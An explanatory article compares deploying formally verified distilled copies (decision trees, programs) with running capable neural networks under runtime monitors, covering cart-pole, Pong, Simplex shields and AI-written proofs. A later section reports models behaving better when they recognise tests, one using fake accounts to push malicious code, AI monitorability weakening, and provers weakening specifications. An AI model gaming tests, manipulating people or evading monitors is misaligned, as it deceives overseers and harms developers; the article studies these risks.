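# Deploying a weaker verified copy instead of the capable original model

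## What a verified copy is

A verified copy is a simple model trained to imitate a more capable one, called the teacher, and then proved to have a stated property. For example, the proof might show that a robot controlled by the copy will not tip over within a given time. The teacher is usually a large neural network, which can be very good at a task but too complicated for anyone to prove much about. The copy is often a decision tree, a fixed set of yes-or-no questions with an action at the end of each path, and it usually does the task somewhat worse. Developers face a choice between the two wherever a rare mistake could do serious harm. Most research on this choice comes from robotics and control.

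### Policies, states and rewards

The standard small example is cart-pole. A cart runs along a short track with a pole hinged on top, and a controller has to keep the pole upright by pushing the cart left or right at every time step. Four numbers, together called the *state*, describe the situation completely: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. A *policy* is a rule that maps each state to an action, here a push left or right. In the usual version, the controller earns a *reward* of one point for every step until the pole falls or the cart leaves the track. Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy by trial and error to increase the total reward.

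A policy also affects which states come up. A controller that corrects early rarely meets a pole leaning at a steep angle, and a sluggish one meets it all the time. The *state distribution* of a policy records how often each state occurs when that policy is in charge. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, build it up one step at a time. At step 0 all the probability sits on the starting state. After that,

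d_t(s) = Σ_s′ P(s′, π(s′), s) · d_{t−1}(s′)

where π is the policy and P(s′, a, s) is the probability that action a, taken in state s′, leads to state s. Averaging d_t over all the steps of a run gives the state distribution. Since π sits inside the formula, two policies that differ in only a few states can end up with quite different distributions. An image classifier has no such problem, because the next photograph does not depend on how it labelled the last one. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, treat this feedback as the main reason why policies need verification methods of their own.

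### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. The name comes from Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, who wanted models that took less compute to run. A good classifier's output contains more than its top answer. It may give a picture of a BMW a tiny probability of being a garbage truck and a far tinier one of being a carrot, and a smaller model can use those ratios to learn something about how to generalise. In their test on handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one trained in the ordinary way made 146. When they also trained the smaller network to match the large one's probabilities, it made 74.

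The procedure is much the same for a policy. The developer collects states, records what the teacher does in each, and fits the copy to those records. The copy need not be a neural network. Bastani and colleagues got a perfect score on cart-pole from a distilled decision tree with one test and two possible outcomes.

### How formal verification works

The usual way to check a policy is to run it from many starting states and count the failures, but this can miss rare failures. *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) examined six cart-pole trees whose average scores were all close to the maximum. One of them failed from 12 of 100 million sampled starting states, so a test of 1,000 runs would have had about a 1 in 8,000 chance of finding a failure.

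Formal verification covers every starting state in a given range at once. In the version that Bastani and colleagues used for cart-pole, it goes like this:

1. Write a *specification*, the precise statement of the property to be proved. Theirs was that if all four numbers start within 0.05 of zero, the pole's lean never exceeds a set limit.
2. Write an *environment model*, a function f that gives the next state from the current state and action. The true equations of motion are nonlinear. Bastani and colleagues replaced them with a linear approximation that is good while the pole is nearly upright.
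3. Turn everything into constraints. Each time step gets its own variables for state and action. Some constraints tie each state to the one before it through f, others tie each action to its state through the policy, and a final one asserts the opposite of the specification, namely that at some step the pole leans too far.
4. Give the constraints to a solver, a program that looks for numbers satisfying all of them together. If no such numbers exist, the failure is impossible and the property holds. If the solver finds some, they are a *counterexample*: a particular start, and a particular run from it, in which the pole leans too far.

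The result holds for one policy, one environment model and one stretch of time. Bastani and colleagues wanted a proof that covered all time but settled for one that covered ten steps. König and colleagues confirmed that all six of their trees are safe for ten steps, then found runs in which two of them fail before step 200.

Reachability analysis is another way to do steps 3 and 4. It pushes whole sets of states forward through time. König and colleagues start with a box containing every allowed starting state. They cut the box wherever the tree's output changes and move each piece forward one step under its own action. Then they draw a new box around the result, check whether any box sticks out of the safe region, and repeat. Each new box is slightly larger than the set of states it has to contain, so a verdict of "safe" is a proof, but a verdict of "unsafe" may be a false alarm.

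The cart-pole property above is a *closed-loop* property, because it concerns how the policy and the environment affect each other over time. An *open-loop* property concerns a single output for a single input, for example that the policy pushes right whenever the pole leans right by more than some angle. Open-loop properties need no environment model and are much easier to prove, but they guarantee less. Marzari and colleagues note that a policy can pass a local check at every step and still drift into an unsafe state over a long run, because small errors add up.

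In both cases somebody has to think of the property first. A solver won't detect that the specification omits the end of the track, and *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) describes the design of a set of checks that covers every risk as an open problem.

### Why a decision tree is easier to check

If each question in a tree compares one number with a threshold, each path through the tree corresponds to a box of states in which the action never changes. A tree with 50 end points splits the state space into 50 boxes, which a verifier can check one by one.

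The common kind of neural network also divides the state space into regions, but implicitly. Each of its internal units, or neurons, is either off (its output is zero) or on (it passes its input along), and the solver has to consider both cases. *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers* (Chang, Dahlin and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of a network with a single hidden neuron that follows the rule "take action 1 if this input is at most 0.001, otherwise take action 3". The rule needs two constraints when written as a tree, but the network needs five and an extra variable for the neuron's output, all of which must be repeated for every time step in the proof. With n neurons there can be up to 2ⁿ combinations of on and off. Good verifiers rule out most of these without trying them, but Marzari and colleagues report that the worst case still grows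 exponentially with network size.

A theoretical result also supports this. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, studied how hard it is to find the smallest change to an input that flips a model's answer, which is close to what a robustness check does. For a tree, one can count how many input values would have to change to reach each end point with a different answer, then keep the smallest count. This takes polynomial time. For neural networks of the kind just described, the problem is NP-complete, so no algorithm is fast on every case unless P = NP. The result is for models with yes-or-no inputs. Trees also have less of an advantage on some questions, such as finding the smallest set of input values that settles the answer, which is NP-complete even for the family of diagrams that includes trees.

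A tree makes the policy easier to verify, but the environment and the number of time steps are as troublesome as before. Chang and colleagues converted small cart-pole networks into exactly equivalent trees and tried to verify each over the whole run at once, as in the numbered steps above. They could not verify either within 60,000 seconds when the run was longer than ten steps. Working forward one step at a time got them to 25 steps, with the trees up to twice as fast. König and colleagues got much further with their boxes, but their verifier ran out of memory before proving any cart-pole tree safe for the full 200 steps.

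A copy that a solver can check easily may still be hard for a person to read. Ringer and Tokic (2026) observe in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* that trees extracted from neural networks are often too large for people to understand reliably.

### Copies that explain and copies that replace

People make checkable copies for two purposes, and the standard of success depends on the purpose. They use an explaining copy to study the teacher, which stays deployed. They deploy a replacing copy instead of the teacher.

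The usual measure of a copy is its *fidelity*: how often, or how closely, its outputs match the teacher's on a stated set of inputs. When the outputs are separate actions, the formula is a simple count:

fidelity = (number of inputs on which copy and teacher choose the same action) / (number of inputs tested)

A proof about an explaining copy applies to the teacher only as far as the two agree, and even high agreement may not be enough. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) distilled the neural networks steering a team of simulated drones into decision trees of about 1,800 questions each, with a fidelity of 97.9% on states held back from training. Model checking found that the trees had a 0.3% chance of a collision per run, but Farooq and Iqbal meant to fly the networks. If copy and teacher disagree in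 a fraction ε of states and a run lasts H steps, the teacher's collision probability can be as high as the copy's plus H × ε, in the worst case where every disagreement leads to a crash. With 200 steps and 2.1% disagreement, the added term is 4.2. Since no probability exceeds 1, the bound rules nothing out, and Farooq and Iqbal call it vacuous.

They fell back on simulating the networks directly and found collisions in 0.2% of runs. This is reassuring, but it is a test result, and the proof about the trees adds little to it. An explaining copy gives a real guarantee when it matches the network exactly, as with the converted trees of Chang and colleagues, who verify the tree and run the network. So far, exact matching works for small networks.

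When the copy replaces the original, the worst-case sum does not arise, because the proof is about the model that runs. The copy has to behave well, and fidelity to the original is only a means to that. In cart-pole, a push either way does little harm when the pole is almost upright and almost still, so a copy could disagree with the original in many such states without performing much worse. But a copy could also agree 99% of the time and be wrong exactly when the pole is about to fall. Farooq and Iqbal's drone study shows a mild version of this. Only 7% of the disagreements between the tree and the network occurred when drones were close to colliding, and 68% occurred in crowded areas. Farooq and Iqbal think this is why the tree and the network had nearly the same collision figures but differed by 4.4 percentage points in how often they captured every target.

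Research on distillation outside the control literature also finds that a copy can match its teacher more closely without performing better. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, distilled an image classifier into a second network of identical design. The copy started out more accurate than its teacher, but as they added training data it matched the teacher more closely and became less accurate. When the teacher was a group of three networks, which was clearly stronger than the copy, fidelity and accuracy rose together. Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, found that distillation made small language models better at mathematics problems, but found no statistically significant link overall between how well a copy performed and how often it agreed with its teacher.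 Imitation is therefore most useful when the teacher is much stronger than the copy, and even then a fidelity score can't replace measuring what the copy does.

### Small copies and checkable copies

Most distilled models are made to save money or time, as in Hinton and colleagues' original work, but a model small enough for that may still be too large to verify. In *Refactoring Neural Networks for Verification*, Shriver, Xu and colleagues (2019) used distillation explicitly to make networks easier to verify. They started from DAVE-2, which computes steering angles from road images, and trained smaller networks to match it.

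| Network | Neurons | Average time to check one property | Mean squared error against the original |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 82,669 | about 20,000 s, result "unknown" | – |
| Moderately reduced copy | 74,045 | about 5,000 s | 0.008 |
| Heavily reduced copy | 161 | about 30 s | 0.062 |

The moderately reduced copy stays close to the original and can be verified, but verifying each property takes well over an hour. The tiny copy is quick to check but no longer steers like the original. Shriver and colleagues look for a "sweet spot" between the two, and whether one exists depends on the task and on how much error the developer can accept. A decision tree addresses the same problem by changing the kind of model as well as its size.

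### Three positions

Suppose a developer has a capable network that nobody can check. One view, represented by Bastani and colleagues, is that the developer should distil the network into a model simple enough to verify, prove the properties that matter, and deploy that copy instead. A second view is that the developer should deploy the network itself under a *runtime monitor*, which checks each proposed action and hands control to a simple safe controller when a check fails. A third is that the developer doesn't need a network to copy, because reinforcement learning can train a checkable model directly.

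## The case for shipping the verified copy

People who favour shipping the copy want to use the capable model to discover how to do the task, and then have a simpler system do it instead. They think that wherever a mistake could do serious harm, developers should run only systems they can prove things about.

The view assumes that large neural networks beat simple models because they are easier to train, not because they can represent policies that simple models can't. Bastani and colleagues take this idea from earlier distillation research, and Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably Safe Systems*, extend it to AI in general. Training can improve a network in small steps because a small change to one of its internal numbers makes a small change to its output. Nobody can search Python programs that way. But this advantage no longer matters once training is over, and Tegmark and Omohundro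 expect ordinary code to carry out the learned method just as well. If they are right, the developer gains a proof and loses very little capability.

### The experiments of 2018

The original example is VIPER, an algorithm that Bastani and colleagues published in 2018. It trains a decision tree by running the tree and using a neural network's actions as the training labels for the states the tree reaches. The tasks it was tested on are simple by today's standards.

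The best-known example is the Atari game Pong, played over 21 rounds with a point won or lost in each. The teacher worked from screen images and won every round in 50 games. The tree, which had 769 nodes counting both questions and end points, also won every round. But instead of images it received seven numbers describing how the ball and paddle were moving, so proofs about the tree don't cover the step from image to numbers.

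Bastani and colleagues had no equations to model the Atari game, so they could not prove that the tree never loses a point. Instead, they checked an open-loop property called robustness, which is how far the seven numbers can change before the tree chooses a different action. Finding the nearest end point with a different action took just under 2.9 seconds for each of five random states.

For comparison, they trained a separate neural network on the same seven numbers and ran Reluplex, then a leading verifier for neural networks, on the same five states. Reluplex took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds on four of the states and had not finished the fifth after an hour. Its answers were accurate only to within 0.1, compared with 0.00001 for the tree.

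The gap is large, but the comparison covers only five states, the tree was not trained to imitate that network, and verifiers for networks have improved since 2018. The size of a tree also affects how long it takes to verify. A tree trained with an older method needed 7,967 nodes to reach the same perfect score, and each check of it took 36 to 40 seconds, longer than the fastest check of the network.

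### Proving that a tree never loses

To get a closed-loop proof, Bastani and colleagues wrote their own version of Pong. It has a wall in place of the opponent, no friction, and a paddle along the bottom of the screen that moves left, moves right or stays put. They distilled a neural network into a tree with 31 nodes, and both played perfectly in simulation. They then tried to prove that the tree never misses the ball:

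1. Describe the state. Five numbers are enough: the ball's horizontal and vertical position, its horizontal and vertical velocity, and the paddle's position. The screen is 30 units wide and 20 high, and the paddle is 8 units long.
2. Put a lower limit on the ball's vertical speed, here 1 unit per step. A ball drifting almost sideways could take any length of time to come down, and no fixed number of steps would cover it.
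3. Choose an *invariant*, a condition that keeps coming true again. Theirs is that a ball in the upper half of the screen will be in the upper half again within 40 steps, which is long enough for the slowest allowed ball to travel down the screen and back. A ball that gets past the paddle ends the game and never comes back, so the invariant rules out a loss.
4. Extend the result to all time. The invariant has to hold for every ball position in the upper half, every allowed velocity and every paddle position. When the ball returns, the game is therefore in a state that the invariant covers, and the same reasoning applies to the next trip. A proof about 40 steps becomes a proof about a game of any length.
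5. Turn the invariant into constraints. Bastani and colleagues divide the states into regions in which each new state is a linear function of the last one. Let φ_t stand for "step t follows the rules of the game and the tree's choice of action", and ψ_t for "the ball is in the upper half at step t". The statement to prove is then (φ₁ and φ₂ and … and φ₄₀ and ψ₀) implies (ψ₁ or ψ₂ or … or ψ₄₀).
6. Ask a solver for a game that makes this statement false. If no such game exists, the tree never loses.

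Z3, a standard solver, found that the paddle can swing back and forth and miss the ball when the ball starts near the edge of the screen.

Bastani and colleagues examined the case by hand and found two repairs. The tree was taking a plainly bad action in one region of the state space, so they added a question at the top that catches those states and gives a safer action. Alternatively, they could leave the tree unchanged and lengthen the paddle from 8 units to 9. When they ran the verification again after either repair, Z3 proved that the tree never loses. Each run took just under five seconds.

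The first repair shows a practical advantage of trees. The new question changes the tree's behavior only in the states it applies to, whereas retraining a neural network to fix one mistake can change what it does elsewhere. The second repair, lengthening the paddle, requires control of the environment, which most developers don't have.

The start that defeated the copy did not defeat the original neural network, so an opponent of copies could fairly object that the copy had a fault its teacher lacked. Bastani and colleagues reply that they cannot tell whether some other start would defeat the network. After the repair, the copy has no losing starts, at least in this model of the game, while the network is only known not to have lost in the games observed. The case for shipping the copy is that this guarantee makes it the better choice, even if the network plays better.

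### What the cart-pole proofs leave out

Toy Pong suits this kind of proof unusually well because its rules are linear within each region and the ball keeps returning to the same half of the screen. Cart-pole suits it less well. The three-node tree had to keep the pole up while moving the cart to the right, and Z3 took 1.5 seconds to prove it safe for ten steps. That is only a twentieth of a full run, because Bastani and colleagues had no invariant for this task. The proof also relies on the linear equations of motion.

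They intended the property as a simple stand-in for the goal of making a walking robot run as fast as it can while provably never falling over. A guarantee that covers only ten time steps is weak by that standard. They suggested that an invariant could remove the time limit, as one had in toy Pong, and that upper and lower bounds on the true equations could replace the linear approximation.

They also tried to prove that a cart-pole tree is *stable*, meaning that the system settles back to the upright position after a small disturbance. The attempt failed because the reward only required the pole not to fall. Neither the neural network nor the tree distilled from it was stable, although both had perfect scores.

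Bastani and colleagues therefore switched to a teacher from classical control theory. This controller calculates its actions from the equations of motion and is guaranteed to be stable for the linear version of those equations. The new copy again had three nodes, but each of its two end points held a linear formula for the force on the cart instead of the fixed action used in the earlier tree.

To prove stability, they looked for a *Lyapunov function*, a quantity that is zero at the goal, positive everywhere else, and always falling as the system moves. If one exists, the system must end up at the goal. The tree makes the search easier because it applies a single formula to all the states around the upright position, so the verifier can treat it there as one simple controller. The proof took 3.9 seconds and covers every starting state in which all four numbers are within 0.03 of zero. It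 relies on a polynomial approximation of the equations, which is more accurate than the linear one but not exact.

An exhaustive search of the states, which Bastani and colleagues believed was the only option for neural networks at the time, ran for more than ten minutes and verified a region 10⁻¹⁵ times as large. The episode also shows that the choice of teacher matters to the proof, because a high-scoring teacher may lack the property that the developer wants to prove.

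### Code that carries its own proof

Tegmark and Omohundro apply the same reasoning to far more powerful systems. Their central idea is *proof-carrying code*, which George Necula proposed in a 1998 thesis. A program comes with a formal proof that it meets a specification, and the receiving machine checks the proof before running the program.

Tegmark and Omohundro imagine AI discovering useful knowledge and algorithms and writing them up as proof-carrying code. Manufacturers would build hardware that runs only such code, with stricter specifications where the risk is greater. A DNA synthesis machine, for example, would not operate without a proof that the order was safe. They expect that the deployed programs will generally not be neural networks, though they call this prediction controversial.

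One advantage of this scheme is that nobody has to trust the AI that does the discovering. Finding a proof can be very hard, because the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length, but checking one is routine. The checker for one formal language, Metamath, is 300 lines of Python. Tegmark and Omohundro would let AI write the code and the proof but never the checker, and would keep people in charge of the specification. Kleppmann (2025) similarly argues in *Prediction* that language models' tendency to make things up does no harm in a proof, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again.

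Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that safety requires proof. By Gödel's completeness theorem, a statement that is true in every model of a theory has a proof. Because computers have finitely many states, the two conclude that any safety property without a proof can be violated, and that a sufficiently capable adversary may well find out how.

A safe system has a proof of safety in principle, if only by going through every state one at a time. But a machine with n bits of memory can have 2ⁿ states, so the proof may be far too long for anyone to find or store. The argument therefore doesn't show that a system is unsafe if its developer can't find a proof. It does give a reason to build systems that are easy to prove things about, and so to prefer simple copies.

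### Turning a network into a program

Someone still has to get the knowledge out of the network, and Tegmark and Omohundro see two ways to do it. A language model could write out its learned knowledge as code, although they worry that this may require human-level intelligence and so arrive too late. Alternatively, another AI could examine the network's internals and reconstruct the algorithm the network has learned.

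Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, tried the second approach on a small scale, with Tegmark among the authors. Their method, MIPS, takes a network that reads a list one item at a time and updates a memory as it goes. It works like this:

1. Search for the smallest network that does the task with perfect accuracy on test data.
2. Simplify the network. Many different settings of its internal numbers produce the same behaviour, so MIPS transforms them into a simpler equivalent form and rounds any number within 0.01 of an integer.
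3. Record the memory's contents over many inputs and look for a pattern. In a network that adds binary numbers, about 10,000 recorded memories fell into four tight clusters, which stand for two bits: the digit to write down and the digit to carry. Integers are harder to recognise. If the memory takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, each is 0.2 plus a multiple of 1.5, and the network is really storing 1, 2, 4 and 5.
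4. Make a table of how the bits or integers change with each input, find a short formula that reproduces the table, and write it out as Python.

Michaud and colleagues tested MIPS on 62 tasks that each involve turning one or two short lists of integers into another list. MIPS produced a correct program for 32 of them. GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's newest model, wrote correct programs for 30 when given examples, but failed on 13 that MIPS solved.

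These results support the idea that a network can contain a compact algorithm worth extracting, but they also show that extraction is hard even in favourable cases. Michaud and colleagues had removed every task that the network could not learn perfectly, so the network had a complete solution to each of the 30 tasks where MIPS failed. They counted a task as solved if the extracted program was perfectly accurate on test inputs. They did not require a proof, although the programs are much easier to verify than a network.

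It is also unclear how far the idea extends beyond such tasks. There is a short algorithm for adding binary numbers, but there may be none for translating a novel. A program that translated as well as the network could then be just as large and hard to understand. Tegmark and Omohundro assume that a compact algorithm exists when they expect ordinary code to perform as well as the network.

### AI-written proofs

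In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that no AI could yet verify code automatically at the scale they needed. This has changed quickly. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a collaboration with the company Theorem in which Anthropic's model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

The work started from fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether any of them crashes it. Claude proved that no input under 64 megabytes can crash any of 239 such test programs on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The proofs do not establish that the libraries compute the right answers. For a program of 18,000 machine instructions,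 the proof ran to about 600,000 lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). Claude also found hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed.

In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) used AI agents to prove that the standard implementation of the protocol behind the messaging app Signal does more than avoid crashing. Among other things, they proved at the level of machine code that it authenticates the people talking and that stealing current keys does not expose past messages. The proofs are about 6.5 million lines long and rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor descriptions that people have to trust.

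Proof length is no longer much of an obstacle. In Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), Claude wrote a computer-checked proof of the theorem, with 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems, in 11 days. Tegmark and Omohundro had expected AI to make progress by splitting proofs into smaller goals this way. If a search for a proof of length 2n has to cover about 2²ⁿ possibilities, two separate searches for proofs half as long have to cover only about 2ⁿ each.

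Knowing that the proof is about the right thing remains difficult. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work for a company that sells formal verification, give an example from mathematics in *The proof is in the spec*. Researchers gave an AI system a deliberately wrong step to translate into formal language: if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 45). The system declared x to be a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false step became provable, and any checker would accept the proof.

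The same thing can happen with software. When another group asked Claude for a formal model of Etcd, a widely used data store, it produced essentially the textbook description of the protocol Etcd uses. The description passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's actual code. Tolmach and Klaus warn that an AI agent rewarded for completing proofs has an incentive to weaken the statement it is supposed to prove.

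Proofs about compiled code avoid part of this problem, because they concern the program that runs and not an AI's description of it. Claude also had a specification to start from, in the fuzz tests. But for a new program, much depends on people controlling the specification, as Tegmark and Omohundro require, and reading it carefully. If a capable model wrote the copy, the proof and the specification, it could satisfy the checker without proving anything useful.

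These proofs are also about ordinary software, such as Signal's code, which was not extracted from a neural network. They still make it more plausible that developers could verify a program extracted from a capable model.

### When the original can recognise a test

A developer who tests the capable model thoroughly and ships it may still miss failures. The toy Pong tree played perfectly in simulation, yet there was a starting position from which it would lose. Some language models can also now recognise when they are being tested, so their good behaviour in a test may be weak evidence of how they will behave in use.

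*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, measured how often Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in a task designed to tempt it. The model took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions opened with a line explaining that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same line lowered the previous version's rate only from 57% to 53%. The results come from a couple of days' work on a single task, and peralice calls them very tentative.

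Anthropic's own audits provide similar evidence. The company used interpretability tools to look for signs that a model privately regarded a situation as a test and let this influence a real choice. It found them in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). cheema complains that Anthropic says little about how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

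In practice, a good evaluation result is hard to interpret when the model may have recognised the test. During an evaluation by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was due to improved training or to the newer models realising that they were in a test.

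More careful observation might settle such disputes, but it is getting harder. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the usual approach to monitoring, in which one AI system reviews another's actions and written reasoning. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues find that many of the properties that let a monitor catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

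A proof avoids the problem of models recognising tests because it covers every input in its range, whether or not the input looks like a test. The toy Pong tree receives five numbers, none of which could indicate that it was being observed. A proof about a program that reads ordinary text would have to cover every possible text, which is much harder. The models that recognise tests are large language models, so this argument matters in practice only if developers can make verified copies of comparable models.

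### How large verified copies are

The published examples are small, although comparing them is awkward because the proofs cover such different things.

| Copy | Size | What the check covered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cart-pole tree, Bastani and colleagues | 3 nodes | The pole stays up for ten steps, with linear equations of motion |
| Toy Pong tree, Bastani and colleagues | 31 nodes, plus a repair | The tree never loses, in a game of any length |
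| Atari Pong tree, Bastani and colleagues | 769 nodes | How far the input can change at five states before the action does |
| Drone trees, Farooq and Iqbal | About 1,800 questions each | A 0.3% chance of collision per run, in a model of the drones |
| Reduced steering network, Shriver and colleagues | 74,045 neurons | Properties of single steering outputs |

The steering network has by far the most parts, but the guarantee proved for it concerns a single output, which is among the weakest kinds of property to prove. The only guarantee in the table that holds forever is for a 31-node tree that plays an invented game. Bastani and colleagues extracted a much bigger tree, with 9,757 nodes, for a simulated running robot, but they reported no proof about it.

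None of these projects produced a verified copy of a general language model, and neither Tegmark and Omohundro nor Michaud and colleagues offer one. Tegmark and Omohundro consider the inner workings of language models far too messy to verify easily. A general assistant is hard to verify partly because of its size, but also because it lacks the five-number state, exact rules for what happens next, and clear definition of losing that toy Pong has. Tegmark and Omohundro would like a proof that an AI never lies, but that would require a formal definition of lying that covers every conversation.

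They propose starting with smaller goals that people can already specify, such as making it impossible to get into a computer without valid credentials. A capable model could then write a separate program for each job, with a proof attached, and no one would need to copy the whole model. The Signal proofs suggest that this is becoming realistic for security software. This approach would leave out the work people most want a general model to do, such as giving advice or deciding what to do in an unfamiliar situation, because no one has yet written down what a correct answer is.

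## The case for deploying the original under a runtime monitor

The first argument for keeping the original in use is that it performs better. A copy usually loses some of that performance, even in states where the original behaved safely. Copies also have faults of their own. Alizadeh Alamdari, Avni and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Methods with a Touch of Magic*, expect a tree extracted from a network to violate its specification in many places, and they think it is hard to repair such a tree by hand without making it worse at the task. They add that some designers will prefer the network anyway, because networks tend to generalise better than trees.

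If a controller goes wrong in one action out of many thousands, the developer may only need to block that action, which a small piece of verified software might be able to do. A more ambitious view is that verifiers can now prove properties of the network itself, so it needs neither a copy nor a monitor.

### The Simplex architecture

Control engineers have a standard design, the Simplex architecture, for running a controller that they can't verify. *Case Study* (Yang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a complex controller combined with a verified safety controller and a rule for switching between them. The safety controller, or fallback, can be slow and clumsy because it only has to keep the system safe.

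The switching rule depends on the *recoverable set*, a set of states in which the fallback provably keeps the system safe and never lets it leave the set. At every time step:

1. The monitor reads the current state, and the complex controller proposes an action.
2. The monitor uses an environment model to predict the state that this action would lead to.
3. If the predicted state is in the recoverable set, the action goes ahead.
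4. Otherwise the fallback chooses the action.

The complex controller gets control back as soon as it proposes an action that passes the check.

Suppose the system is in a recoverable state. If the action proposed by the complex controller passes the check, it leads to another recoverable state. If it fails, the fallback takes over in a state it can handle, and its action also keeps the system recoverable. So a system that starts in a recoverable state stays in one, whatever the complex controller proposes. The argument doesn't depend on how the complex controller works, so that controller can be a neural network of any size.

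### A cart and a wall

Suppose a network drives a cart towards a wall, and the fallback simply brakes at 2 metres per second squared until the cart stops. From a speed of v, the cart needs v²/4 metres to stop. If x is its distance from the wall, the recoverable set is every state in which

x ≥ v² / 4

The monitor checks an action every half second. If the network proposes an acceleration a, the speed and distance half a second later will be

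v′ = v + a/2

x′ = x − v/2 − a/8

Suppose the cart is 10 metres from the wall, moving at 4 metres per second, and the network keeps outputting an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared.

| Step | Current state | Predicted state if the cart accelerates | Distance then needed to stop | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 m, 4 m/s | 7.75 m, 5 m/s | 6.25 m | Network accelerates |
| 2 | 7.75 m, 5 m/s | 5 m, 6 m/s | 9 m | Fallback brakes |
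| 3 | 5.5 m, 4 m/s | 3.25 m, 5 m/s | 6.25 m | Fallback brakes |

At the start of step 2, the cart has 1.5 metres more than it needs to stop. After half a second of braking, it still has 1.5 metres to spare, because its stopping distance shrinks by exactly the distance it travels. The fallback therefore never takes the cart out of the recoverable set.

A monitor that only checked for a collision in the next half second would have allowed the second acceleration, since the cart would still have been 5 metres from the wall. But by then the cart would have needed 9 metres to stop. The monitor has to switch to the fallback while the fallback can still stop the cart in time.

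### Shielding with a verified program

Finding a fallback and its recoverable set is easy for a cart but much harder for most machines. Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019) automated this in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*. They distil the network into a simple program, prove that the program is safe, and use it as the fallback while the network normally controls the machine. They call the program and its check a *shield*. The fallback is therefore a verified copy, and the disagreement with people who would deploy the copy is about which of the two should normally be in control.

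One of their examples is a pendulum balanced upright, like cart-pole without the cart. Its state consists of an angle η and an angular velocity ω. The method works like this:

1. Choose a simple form for the program. Here the action is θ₁η + θ₂ω, with two numbers θ₁ and θ₂ to find.
2. Run the program in simulation and compare its actions with the network's in the states that the program reaches. Adjust the two numbers to bring the actions closer together, with a large penalty for reaching an unsafe state. The result was −12.05η − 5.87ω, which pushes back harder the further the pendulum leans and the faster it falls.
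3. Look for a function E of the state that is positive in every unsafe state, is zero or negative in every starting state, and never increases from one step to the next while the program is in control. If such a function exists, E starts at or below zero and can't rise above it, so the pendulum never reaches an unsafe state. The states where E ≤ 0 form the recoverable set. Zhu and colleagues used polynomials of degree four and let a solver find the coefficients.
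4. If the solver finds no such function, shrink the range of starting states and try again. Then pick a start that the proof doesn't cover and build another program for it, until the programs together cover every start.

A proof of this kind has no time limit, unlike Bastani and colleagues' proof for cart-pole, which covers only ten time steps. Zhu and colleagues proved that their four-piece cart-pole program keeps the pole within 30 degrees of upright and the cart within 0.3 metres of the centre forever, although they too used simplified equations of motion.

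### How often the shield intervenes

Zhu and colleagues tested shields on 15 simulated control tasks, running each task 1,000 times for 5,000 steps. The network never failed on seven of the tasks. On the other eight it failed between 8 and 371 times, and the shield prevented every failure. They also compared how many steps the system took to settle into a steady state.

| Task | Failures without shield | Actions overridden | Extra running time | Steps to settle, shielded network | Steps to settle, program alone |
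| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pendulum | 60 | 65 | 9.7% | 44 | 59 |
| Cart-pole | 47 | 1,799 | 5.6% | 681 | 1,913 |
| Self-driving car | 61 | 236 | 4.7% | 146 | 514 |
| Platoon of eight cars | 40 | 1,080 | 6.1% | 39 | 55 |
| Oscillator with filter | 371 | 93,703 | 21.3% | 694 | 1,135 |

The cart-pole result is good evidence for keeping the original. The shield overrode fewer than one action in 2,700, and the shielded network settled in about a third of the time the program needed. A developer who shipped the program would have had the same safety guarantee with much worse performance. The shield added less than 10% to the running time on every task except the oscillator.

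However, the comparison probably exaggerates what a developer would lose by shipping a copy. Zhu and colleagues wanted programs that were safe and resembled the network, but did not require them to perform as well as the network did. They built each program from linear formulas, and a larger copy designed to replace the network might have done better.

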